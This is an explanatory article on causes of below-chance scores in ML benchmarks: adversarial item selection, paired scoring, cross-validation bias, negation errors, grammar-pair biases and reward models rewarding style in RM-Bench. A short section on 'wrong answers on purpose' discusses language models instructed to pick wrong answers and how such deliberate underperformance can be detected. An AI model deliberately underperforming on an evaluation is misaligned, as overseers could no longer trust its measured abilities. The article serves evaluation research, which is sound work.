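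A low score on a fresh model, one not used in the selection, is therefore more informative than a low score on the target. A fresh model that guessed on the kept NLI items would score 33%. To score lower, it has to give the same wrong answers as the target more often than guessing would. The RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI was never a target, yet it scored 25.4% on A2 and 22.1% on A3. Each test set has at least 1,000 items, so sampling error can't explain these scores. BERT, which differs more from the targets of those rounds, was closer to chance at about 29%. RoBERTa scored well above chance on the items selected against BERT.

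A shortcut could cause these shared errors, but the hypothesis cues from the previous section do not fully explain them. A RoBERTa model trained on only the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI scored 29.4% on A2 and 32.2% on A3. A full model that followed only those cues would score about the same, but the actual full model scored several points lower.

Wrong labels may also push scores below chance. If an item's label is wrong, every competent model will be marked wrong on it, and selecting items that models fail will collect such items. An expert who reviewed 500 items from each round of *Adversarial NLI* found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable, so such items can explain little of the result there. Automatic selection doesn't include such a review. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used a filtering algorithm and 18 pretrained models,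 and found that the filter favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed. The filter also lowered scores most for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used a panel of models to make selection less dependent on any one of them. For each of 30 languages, linguists wrote sentences with and without grammatical errors, and the model being tested has to say whether a sentence contains an error. A sentence qualified if at least two of five panel models misjudged it. The researchers then kept 100 sentences per language, half with errors and half without, favoring those that the most panel models had misjudged.

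Even people who answered by tossing a coin would score below chance on a test made this way. If five people label each sentence by coin toss and the researchers keep only the sentences that at least two of them get wrong, the five will average 42% accuracy on those sentences. If the researchers keep only the sentences that at least four get wrong, the average will be 17%. A sixth person who also tossed a coin, but whose answers weren't used in the selection, would still average 50%.

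The benchmark's main score is the correlation, introduced in the first section, between answers and labels. Guessing scores 0. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored only 0.36, and the median of 53 models was −0.02. Two of the panel models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were among the lowest, as expected from the selection. But Qwen 3-235B, which was neither on the panel nor from a panel model's developer, scored lowest, at −0.34. Burkert and colleagues attribute such scores to blind spots that many models share. They suggest that models accept mistakes native speakers often make because those mistakes are common in the training text.

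Because half of the sentences contain errors, a general tendency to call sentences correct cannot produce a negative correlation. The negative correlation is real on these sentences, but it depends on how they were chosen. The median model's correlation was +0.19 on sentences that had tricked two panel models, 0.00 on those that had tricked three, and −0.35 on those that had tricked four or five. These groups have unequal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences, so the figures show a trend rather than exact abilities.

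The researchers also looked for effects on other models from the panel models' developers. They rescored all models on the sentences that would have qualified without a given developer's panel model. Relative to other models, Meta's gained 0.11, DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07, and Google's and OpenAI's hardly changed. The xAI panel model is not among the 53 models, so xAI's gain comes entirely from newer Grok models that share its mistakes.

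Finally, Burkert and colleagues tested five model configurations on 541 sentences left out of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 on these, up from −0.16 on the benchmark, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94, up from 0.36. They conclude that the near-chance benchmark scores reflect the choice of hard sentences, not a general inability to find grammatical errors. That seems right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because at most one panel model had misjudged each of the 541 sentences, so they were in effect selected for being easy.

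An evaluator can avoid both kinds of selection by scoring the model on a random sample of everything the writers submitted, including the items the target model got right. If the score on this sample is no longer below chance, the original result reflects the filtering as much as the model. If the discarded items no longer exist, the next best check is to score retrained copies of the model and unrelated models on the items that were kept.

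### Credit only for complete groups

Some tests ask two linked questions and give credit only if both answers are right. Suppose a test shows two similar pictures and asks whether the dog in each is facing left, and the correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. Guessing at random on each question earns credit for 25% of pairs. A model that always answers "yes" gets one answer right in every pair, so its accuracy is 50% on individual questions and 0% on pairs.

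A milder preference also lowers the score. If a model ignores the pictures and says "yes" with probability $q$, it gets both answers right with probability $q(1-q)$. This is 25% when $q$ is one half, and 16% when $q$ is 0.8. A model that beats chance on single questions can also score below 25% on pairs. If it answers 60% of single questions correctly, its pair score can range from 20%, when every error falls in a different pair, to 60%, when the errors fall two to a pair.

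Counting the pairs with two, one and no correct answers distinguishes a model that gives the same answer to both questions in a pair from one misled by a cue. The last row of the table assumes that the cue causes a wrong answer on 80% of the questions, independently for the two questions in each pair.

| Behaviour | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Single answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
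| Tosses a coin for each question | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Follows a misleading cue | 4% | 32% | 64% | 20% |

The two lower rows have almost the same pair score, but only the misled model's answers are anti-correlated with the correct ones. Evaluators should therefore report all three counts, or at least the accuracy on single answers, before treating a low pair score as evidence of a misleading cue.

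MMVP, a test of this kind introduced in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), consists of questions about visual details in pairs of similar images. All the models tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so they got at least 91% of the pairs right. The paper concludes that the models struggle with visual details. The below-chance scores fit this explanation well, because a model that cannot distinguish two images will tend to give the same answer for both. The scores are not evidence that anything in the images steered the models towards the wrong answer.

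Each of Winoground's 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The model gives every image-caption combination a similarity score. *Winoground* (2022) defines three measures. The text score gives credit if the right caption scores higher for both images, and the image score gives credit if the right image scores higher for both captions. The group score gives credit only if all four comparisons are correct.

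*Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives chance as 1/4 for the text and image scores and 1/6 for the group score. The group score requires four correct comparisons, but chance is 1/6 rather than 1/16 because the comparisons reuse the same four similarity scores. A model gets group credit when the two correct image-caption pairs have the two highest similarity scores. If the scores are random, this happens in one of six equally likely cases.

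*Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports results for several models that compare images with text. CLIP, the best known, chose the right captions on 31.25% of the items, somewhat above chance, but the right images on only 11.00%. Its group score was 8.75%, about half the chance level. SigLIP 2, a newer model, showed the same pattern, scoring 37.25%, 13.25% and 10.75% on these measures. The low image scores mean the models often picked the same image for both captions, which is likely when two captions with identical words receive nearly the same representation and one image fits those words better.

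In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that the group score systematically underestimates what models can do. They propose giving credit when the correct pairing of images and captions has a higher total similarity than the swapped pairing. The following scores show how the two measures can disagree.

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Image 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

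The correct pairs are image 1 with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2. The model gets no credit on the group score because it scores caption 1 above caption 2 for image 2. It does get credit on the matching score, because the scores for the correct pairs total 1.5 and those for the wrong pairs total 1.3. Comparing totals cancels out a general tendency to score one caption or one image higher.

The difference is very large on real tests. The next table covers Winoground, MMVP-VLM (an image-caption version of MMVP), and ColorSwap, in which the captions swap colours between objects. CLIP-B16 and SigLIP-B16 are small models from the same families as those above.

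| Model and test | Group score | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16, Winoground | 7.25% | 60.00% |
| SigLIP-B16, Winoground | 10.25% | 67.00% |
| SigLIP-B16, MMVP-VLM | 22.96% | 81.48% |
| SigLIP-B16, ColorSwap | 30.33% | 88.00% |
| GPT-4.1, Winoground | 69.75% | 91.38% |
| GPT-4.1, MMVP-VLM | 68.15% | 88.52% |

Part of this increase comes from a higher chance level, since random similarity scores earn 50% for matching and 17% for groups. One way to adjust for this is to measure how far a score is from chance to a perfect score. On Winoground, SigLIP-B16's matching score is 34% of the way, while its group score is below chance. GPT-4.1's matching score is 83% of the way and its group score is 64%. The models still do better on the matching score after this adjustment, but by much less than the raw percentages suggest.

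Zhu and colleagues also show how to turn a matching score into a group score. They let the model choose the better pairing, then train it on that choice until the four similarity scores agree with it. This uses no correct answers, but it relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one image. With this method, GPT-4.1 exceeds the estimated human score of 85.5% on Winoground. The comparison favours the model if the people did not get the same help. The group score also measures whether a model can judge an image and a caption without knowing the alternatives, a useful ability that the matching score does not measure.

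The matching results show that CLIP-B16's similarity scores contain some correct information about word order, even though its group score is less than half the chance level. If the model had usually scored the wrong pairings higher, its matching score would have been below 50%. It was 60%, four standard errors above chance on 400 items.

### Cross-validation on small balanced samples

When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, called folds. They train a model on all folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single item.

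The first section described the simplest failure, in which a program predicts the most common training label and gets every item wrong. With ten "yes" and ten "no" items, for example, holding out a "yes" leaves nine "yes" and ten "no" for training, so the program predicts "no".

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that the same imbalance affects ordinary classifiers. Let the labels be 0 and 1, with average $\mu$ over $N$ items. After item $j$ with label $y_j$ is held out, the average of the training labels is

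$$\mu_{-j} = \frac{\mu N - y_j}{N-1}.$$

The average of the training labels is lower by $1/(N-1)$ when the held-out label is 1 than when it is 0, so across the folds it has a correlation of exactly −1 with the label that the model must predict. A classifier that extracts little useful information from the input tends to predict something close to this average, so its predictions lean slightly towards the wrong answer every time.

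They tested this on random features and labels, where there is nothing to learn. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, whose predictions stray further from the training average, both averaged 0.48. A tiny shift in the scores can have a large effect because this measure depends only on their order, and they pooled the scores from all folds before ranking them.

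The remedy is to keep the average training label constant. In their version of leave-one-out, Austin and colleagues also drop a random training item with the opposite label from the held-out item. This brought the score of logistic regression on random data back to about 0.5. On 49 real datasets, the median score rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Several of these datasets scored 0 with ordinary leave-one-out, and none scored below 0.4 after the correction. Ordinary stratification, which aims for the same mix of labels in every fold, works only if the items with each label divide evenly among the folds. With five items per fold and 10% positive labels, it still left a bias.

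In some datasets, the arrangement of the inputs also produces below-chance accuracy, a phenomenon known as anti-learning. The standard example is exclusive-or, in which the answer is "true" if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are four cases, and changing either input changes the answer, so predicting a held-out case from its nearest neighbours will give the wrong answer.

Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020) tested larger versions in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*. One has eight binary inputs, and a row is labelled "true" when an odd number of them are 1, giving 128 true and 128 false rows. They used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that combines the frequency of each label with the frequency of each input value under that label. With leave-one-out, it scored 0% on this dataset, on a second exclusive-or dataset and on one built from a Hadamard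 matrix (a regular pattern of 1 and −1).

The 0% on the eight-input dataset can be worked out by hand. In the full table, each input value occurs in exactly half of the true rows and half of the false rows, so no single input helps predict the answer. Holding out a true row leaves 127 true rows and 128 false ones. Each of the held-out row's eight input values now occurs in 63 of the 127 true rows (49.6%) and 64 of the 128 false rows (50%). The label frequency and all eight inputs therefore slightly favour "false", only because the row was removed.

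Roadknight and colleagues point out that reversing the predictions would give 100% accuracy. On the two exclusive-or datasets, however, the table already contains every possible input, so the reversed classifier would have no new cases to classify. They also found that a small neural network scored above 90% with few folds and well below 50% with many. A shortage of training data can't explain the decline, because more folds mean larger training sets.

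Evidence for anti-learning in real data is weaker. In *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates*, Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues (2013) tried to tell stage 2 from stage 3 tumours with five algorithms and three sets of patient attributes. Average accuracy was 46.7% with ten-fold cross-validation and 45.7% with five-fold. Reversing the predictions of whichever algorithm had done worst gave between 54.7% and 58.5%, better than any unreversed algorithm. But they chose the worst algorithm using the same test results, which makes some improvement likely even if all five were guessing. The algorithms also used the same patients, so their low scores are not independent confirmations.

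Görgen and colleagues list the majority-label predictor and anti-learning among the known causes of below-chance results, along with their own example, trial order in brain imaging. They also describe a statistical cause. The training sets in cross-validation overlap, so the binomial test gives too many significant results, both below and above chance.

They recommend rerunning the complete analysis on data whose correct outcome is known. In their example, the analysis should find a difference between two experimental conditions but ignore trial order. When they used the condition itself as the data, accuracy was 100%, as it should be. When they used the trial number, accuracy was 0% instead of 50%, which exposed the problem. Accuracy on random data averaged about 50%, so that test would have missed the problem. An evaluator who shuffles the labels should therefore also test the variables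 that the design was supposed to balance.

The same check can test a fix. Randomizing the trial order in each run brings the average accuracy on the trial number to 50%, but the accuracy in a single experiment is 0% in three of every eight cases, 75% in four and 100% in one. Holding out two runs with opposite trial orders gives 50% every time.

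## Negated questions, grammar pairs and instructed wrong answers

A language model can score below chance because it overlooks the word "not", because it has learned a misleading pattern of word order, or because someone told it to pick wrong answers. Researchers cannot distinguish these causes from a single score, but they can do so more easily by tracking how the score changes as models get larger, as training goes on, or as the instructions change.

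### Questions with "not" added

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. One of them, NeQA, has 300 two-choice questions. Its creators took an existing set of questions and added "not" after "is", which swaps the right and wrong answers. "A beagle is not a type of..." has the options "dog" and "pigeon", and "pigeon" is now correct. Any quiz with a reversed answer key would probably also make larger models look worse, so the organisers had a sample of the questions checked by people, who agreed with 98% of the answers.

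Small models scored about 50% on NeQA. In many model series, including GPT-3 and Gopher, accuracy fell below chance once training used more than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models cannot handle the question format and guess, while larger ones answer as if "not" were missing. If so, the larger models will get more of these questions wrong as they learn more facts.

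In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on a larger version of NeQA by asking 100 questions with and without the negation. The table lists four GPT-3 models from smallest to largest, and three models from a later series with additional training.

| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 44% | 54% | 98% |
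| GPT-3 babbage | 47% | 54% | 101% |
| GPT-3 curie | 61% | 36% | 97% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 76% | 33% | 109% |
| Later series, davinci | 88% | 31% | 119% |
| Later series, davinci-v2 | 94% | 56% | 150% |
| Later series, davinci-v3 | 95% | 71% | 166% |

A model that ignores "not" gives the same answer to both versions of a question and gets exactly one right, so its accuracies on the two versions add up to 100%. A model that answered everything correctly would reach 200%. Guessing also gives a sum of about 100%, but both accuracies should then be near 50%. Curie's accuracies of 61% and 36% fit a model that ignores "not" much better than one that guesses.

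Zhang and colleagues drew these 100 questions from the parts of the dataset where larger models clearly did better on the original questions, so the effect is clearer here than it would be in a random sample.

They also give a formula for the trend. Let $t$ be the accuracy on the original questions and $s$ the probability that the model treats a negated question differently from the original. The accuracy on negated questions is then $ts + (1-t)(1-s)$, which can be rearranged as

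$$\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 2\left(t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If a model knows more than a guesser, its accuracy is below chance whenever $s$ is less than one half. More knowledge lowers the score in that range and raises it once $s$ exceeds one half. If models gain knowledge steadily as they grow but learn to handle "not" only at a large size, accuracy falls and then rises, a pattern called U-shaped scaling.

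To estimate $s$, the researchers measured how well each model could tell a negated question from its original. The last three models in the table scored 51%, 95% and 99%. From these scores, the formula predicts accuracies of about 14%, 85% and 93% on the negated questions, but the actual accuracies were 31%, 56% and 71%. The researchers mean the formula to explain the shape of the trend, not the exact scores. Still, the shortfall for the two best models suggests that a model can detect the word "not" and fail to use it when answering.

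A training experiment in the same paper provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on sentences with positive or negative sentiment, each followed by a statement such as "This does suggest it is good". A small share of the statements used "does not suggest" instead. When that share was 0.01%, larger models did worse at completing the negated statements. At 0.1%, performance fell and then rose with model size, and at 1%, larger models did better. Rare negation in the training data can therefore by itself make performance on negated statements fall as model size increases.

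### U-shaped scaling

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared four sizes of Google's PaLM, up to 540 billion parameters, using three kinds of prompt. PaLM was large enough to show part of the recovery on the original NeQA.

| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| One solved example | 53.7% | 54.7% | 32.7% | 61.7% |
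| The same example with written reasoning | 53.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 89.0% |

When the prompt contains only the question, accuracy rises again at the largest model size but stays below chance. Random guessing between two answers would score 40% or less on 300 questions only about three times in 10,000. Adding written reasoning to the example raised the 62-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.7% to 69.3% without retraining, so the model already had much of the knowledge and skill the task requires.

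Wei and colleagues offer the same explanation as the contest organisers but call it speculative. *NegVQA* (2025) also found the U shape when it tested 20 models on negated questions about images.

### A word that counts too little

These models do not entirely ignore "not". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a..." and the same sentence without "not". For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for two candidate words. The models preferred the right word in 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with it.

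Yet adding "not" moved the preference towards the right word in at least 95% of the pairs. The shift was often too small to change which word ranked higher, so accuracy did not reflect it.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the later layers' attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. These layers promoted words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When the researchers disabled this attention in one model, Mistral, its accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45.2% to 65.9%. They chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts, so the true gain is probably a little smaller.

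They also tested versions of OLMo 2 saved during training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off near 50%. This pattern suggests that the model's final score of 54% reflects a balance between two opposing tendencies rather than guessing.

More recent models still make this error. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked open-ended questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often a model that had correctly answered the question without "not" gave the same answer to the negated version. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Six open models ranged from 37% to 71%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the rate fell from 61% to 53% to 37% as model size increased, as expected on the rising side of the U-shaped curve.

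This test has no 50% chance level because almost any other city would be correct. The repetition is stronger evidence than a low score on a two-choice test, since a model that guessed a city would rarely pick Madrid. The open models also repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, much as the larger models in the contest did worse because they knew more. However, the odd wording may cause some of the repetition. A model might read "What is by no means the capital of India?" as a mistake and answer the usual question instead.

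Yoon and colleagues found that each model also had favourite replacement answers, such as "Paris" for a city. "Paris" is correct when the question asks for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but wrong when it asks the same about France. Standard fine-tuning on negated questions made Gemma 3 12B rely more on its favourites. The share of answers it changed rose from 53.2% to 94.8% when the original answer was not its favourite replacement, but fell from 34.2% to 18.8% when it was. As with the passives in HANS, training against one error taught the model a simple rule that fails on other cases.

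*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a question expressed the same negation with a prefix or the word "not". A general inability to reason about negated statements would not explain that difference.

A model can give the same answer to a statement and its negation without overlooking "not". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked models whether they agreed with proposals about moral dilemmas, worded as "They should..." or "They should not...". Four small open models disagreed with 76% of the positive proposals and 77% of the negative ones. Either overlooking "not" or a tendency to disagree with everything would produce these figures. Zhang and colleagues' test avoids this ambiguity because "A" and "B" are correct equally often, so a preference for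 one letter gives 50% accuracy.

### Grammar pairs that stay wrong

In the negation tests, a model has to account for one negating word in a question that it can often answer without that word. Models can also score low on grammar tests, which involve no question or instruction. BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar, has 67 categories of sentence pairs, and each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%.

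In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model with the OPT design on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP at many points during training. For each category, they compared the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In 34 categories, perplexity was lower on the grammatical sentences, as it should be, both early and late in training. In nine, perplexity was higher on the grammatical sentences early in training but lower later, and no category changed in the opposite direction. In the remaining 24 (36%), average perplexity was higher on the grammatical sentences in both periods. One of these 24 had reversed by the last few measurements, leaving 23 (34%) that were still wrong at the end.

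Manna and colleagues conclude that most of these preferences, right or wrong, formed by about step 6,000 of 30,800, but the timing is uncertain. One statistical method gave an average change point of step 5,542 for the persistently wrong categories and step 20,367 for those the model later corrected. Another gave around step 7,000 for both. The researchers preferred the first method partly because it separated the groups more clearly, but that is not independent evidence that its estimates are right. Its estimates for individual wrong categories ranged from step 350 to step 28,000.

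A wrong preference in this study also does not always mean accuracy below 50%. The researchers compared the total perplexity of the grammatical sentences in each category with that of the ungrammatical ones, so a few very improbable sentences can decide the result. Suppose the grammatical sentences in three pairs have perplexities of 50, 50 and 300, and the ungrammatical ones 60, 60 and 100. The model is right on two pairs, but the category counts as wrong because the grammatical total is 400 and the ungrammatical total is 220.

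The researchers propose the bigram hypothesis to explain the persistent errors. A bigram is a pair of adjacent words, and a bigram model predicts each word from only the one before it. They suggest that a network behaves roughly like a bigram model early in training. If common word pairs favour the ungrammatical sentences, the network learns the wrong preference at that stage, and later training corrects it only slowly.

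One of their examples pairs "Patrick is irritating to talk to", which is grammatical, with "Patrick is about to talk to", which is not. To detect the error in the second sentence, a model has to connect "about" with the missing object at the end. But in a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a model that used only adjacent words would strongly favor the ungrammatical sentence.

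To check the hypothesis, the researchers judged by hand which sentences the common word pairs would favour. They set aside nine categories in which the model's preference was too weak and five in which the sentences were poorly matched. Among the remaining categories, the hypothesis fitted 12 of the 14 that the model got wrong and all 30 that it got right. The researchers made these judgments after sorting the categories by the model's behaviour, so knowing the answer could have influenced them. They planned a stricter test, in which a bigram model trained on the same 100 million words would have to predict the preferences.

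One category provides better evidence because the researchers changed the words. Its ungrammatical questions separate a noun from its question word, as in "Whose had Anna visited museums?" When the noun is plural, the last two words form an ordinary phrase, and the model preferred the ungrammatical version. When the noun is singular, the phrase becomes "visited museum", which is wrong on its own, and the model strongly preferred the grammatical version. The rule about question words is the same in both cases, so the model was apparently not using it.

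The hypothesis explains how a wrong preference starts, but it explains less well why the preference persists. The hand check did not cover the nine categories that the model corrected late. If common word pairs also favoured the wrong sentences in those categories, something else must explain why the model recovered in some cases and not in others.

"Stuck" may also be too strong, because more training might have corrected some of the errors. The trained model did worse on BLiMP overall than all five reference results the researchers compared it with, including one from a model that looks at only five words at a time.

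Other low scores probably come from the test itself. One of the five poorly matched categories compares sentences such as "Robert has saluted" and "Robert has gone to". The ungrammatical sentences often contain very common phrases such as "go to", while the grammatical ones use rarer verbs such as "vaporize". A low score in this category may only reflect the rarer verbs in the grammatical sentences.

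### Wrong answers on purpose

Clinicians treat a below-chance score on a forced-choice test for feigned memory loss as a sign that the patient recognised the right answers and avoided them. For example, a clinician might show a patient 50 pictures, then show each one again beside a new picture and ask which of the two the patient has seen before. Someone who remembers nothing will get about 25 right on average, and 17 or fewer less than 2% of the time.

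The test detects few of the people who pretend, because they do not have to avoid the right answer every time. Someone who remembers all 50 pictures and deliberately misses 20 scores 60%, which is above chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) reviews this clinical work and describes below-chance scores as rare even among people who fake their symptoms. Such scores are specific (they seldom occur without pretence) but insensitive (most pretenders do not produce them). Clinicians get better results by combining several tests and using cut-off scores.

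The argument that a low score requires knowledge of the right answer is strongest when there are two options, because recognising the wrong one also identifies the right one. With ten options, someone who can spot one obviously wrong option on each question can choose it every time and score 0% without knowing which of the other nine is correct.

Cacioli gave three small language models ten-option questions, for which chance accuracy is 10%, and told them to pick the option they thought least likely to be correct. Two of the three scored below chance. The lowest score was 2.4% in economics, where the same model had scored 54.6% when asked to answer normally.

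The clinical argument also assumes that the person has no other reason to prefer the wrong answer. A clinician can choose pairs of pictures in which neither looks more familiar. Questions for language models often contain something that favours a wrong answer, like the overlooked "not" or the common word pairs above, so a low score is much weaker evidence that a model knew the right answer and avoided it.

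### What makes the score move

If a model scores 30% on a two-choice test with balanced answers, reversing its answers would give 70% whatever caused the low score. Changing the test is more informative, because the change that raises accuracy should depend on the cause.

| Suspected cause | Change to the test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks "not" | Remove "not" and restore the original answer key | About 70%, with the same answers as before |
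| Common word pairs mislead the model | Choose words so that common pairs no longer favour the ungrammatical sentence | A higher score under the same grammatical rule |
| The model follows an instruction to answer wrongly | Ask for the right answer | A higher score on the same questions |

To test the first cause, that the model overlooks "not", comparing its answers to each question with and without the word is more useful than measuring the rise in accuracy. A model that overlooks the word should answer nearly every question the same way in both versions. Accuracy could rise just because removing "not" makes a question more ordinary and perhaps easier.

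Changes in the score during training are useful but less decisive evidence. A model that overlooks "not" should get worse at negated questions as it learns more facts, while a preference based on common word pairs should appear early, before the model has learned much about longer sentences. But the two causes can produce similar changes in score. OLMo 2 did worse on negated prompts early in training and then partly recovered, and the OPT model corrected nine of its early grammar errors. An instruction to answer wrongly is easier to distinguish, because removing it changes the score without any training.

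When a question has more than two options, which wrong answer the model chooses is also informative, as it was for the signals planted in arithmetic problems. A model that overlooks "not" should keep choosing the answer to the original question. There is no reason to expect a model that avoids the right answer to favor any particular wrong one, unless its instructions specify which to choose.

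## RM-Bench: reward models choosing between style and correctness

To test a reward model, researchers give it a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt and check whether the correct one gets the higher score, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model scores each response separately instead of choosing between labels such as "entailment" and "contradiction", so a habit of defaulting to one label, which might explain a low result on HANS, cannot explain one here. If accuracy is well below 50%, the incorrect responses must contain something that raises their scores.

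Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, built a benchmark to measure how often reward models choose a response for its style rather than its correctness. In many earlier benchmarks, a strong language model wrote the better responses and a weak one wrote the worse responses, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. RM-Bench instead pairs responses that mostly come from the same model, GPT-4o, and often differ by a small error. It then varies each response's length and amount of formatting.

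### Six responses, nine comparisons

RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and the safety domain has two parts.

| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 183 | Factually correct answer | Answer with an inserted factual error |
| Mathematics | 529 | Solution with the right result | Solution with a wrong result |
| Code | 228 | Program that passes its tests | Program that fails them |
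| Safety, harmless prompts | 157 | Helpful answer | Unnecessary refusal |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 284 | Refusal | Harmful answer |

For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert errors into its own answers, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several GPT-4o solutions per problem and used answer keys and unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one. GPT-4o, instructed to be over-cautious, wrote the unnecessary refusals, and an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers. The paper also gives a second count of chat prompts, 129, but its chat scores are percentages of 549 comparisons, or three for each of 183 prompts.

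GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and lists. The researchers kept these answers as the most elaborate style. They had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to get a detailed plain version, and then summarise that to get a concise one. Each prompt has three correct and three wrong responses, and pairing each correct response with each wrong one gives nine comparisons.

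| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

If the cue is elaborate style, Easy comparisons are cue-aligned and Hard comparisons are cue-opposed. In Normal comparisons, both responses have the same style. Every prompt contributes three comparisons to each group, so difficult prompts cannot be overrepresented in Hard the way unusual sentences are in many challenge sets.

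One example shows how style can outweigh correctness. In the correct answer, Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

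### What the average hides

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy of the 36 reward models in the full results, but its Hard accuracy was only 46.6%, which Liu and colleagues emphasise is worse than guessing.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 59.2 |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% | 45.2 |
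| Safety, harmless prompts | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% | 6.8 |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 1.8 |
| All | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |

The model's 46.6% average combines about 93% accuracy on the Hard safety comparisons with only 31% on the others. The average is below 50% only because it gives the four domains equal weight. Safety supplies about a third of the prompts, so counting every prompt equally would raise the average to about 51%. We can therefore conclude little from the 3.4-point gap between 46.6% and chance.

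The scores for chat, mathematics and code do not depend on the weighting. The three Hard comparisons for a prompt share some responses, so they are not independent. But even if all three always had the same result for a given prompt, the standard error in each of these domains would be less than four points, and the scores are at least 16 points below 50%.

The contrast with safety suggests that style matters most when the responses differ little in content. A refusal and instructions for robbing a bank have little in common, while two solutions to an algebra problem may differ in one line. A model that adds up evidence from content and style would follow style mainly when the responses have similar content.

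The cue-following equations from the first section imply that a weaker model falls below chance with less reliance on the cue. In code, the Skywork model gets only 56.9% of the Normal comparisons right, so it falls below chance once style decides 12% of the comparisons. In chat, it gets 80.0% right, so style would have to decide 37%. The Hard scores for the two domains are close, but the gap between Easy and Hard is 16 points larger in chat.

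Of the 36 reward models, 26 scored below 50% on Hard. The lowest-scoring model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. It scored 87.0% on Easy, 54.2% on Normal and 15.5% on Hard. The Normal score means it did little better than chance when the two answers had the same style.

### Testing the gap formula

The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy estimates the share of comparisons that style decides. It is 42% for the Skywork model and 25% for Nemotron-340B-Reward, a much larger model from NVIDIA, although Nemotron's Hard accuracy of 56.1% is above chance. The gap is negative for SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which did better on Hard (69.4%) than on Easy (57.5%). SOLAR leans towards concise responses, so its style preference favors the wrong response in the Easy comparisons.

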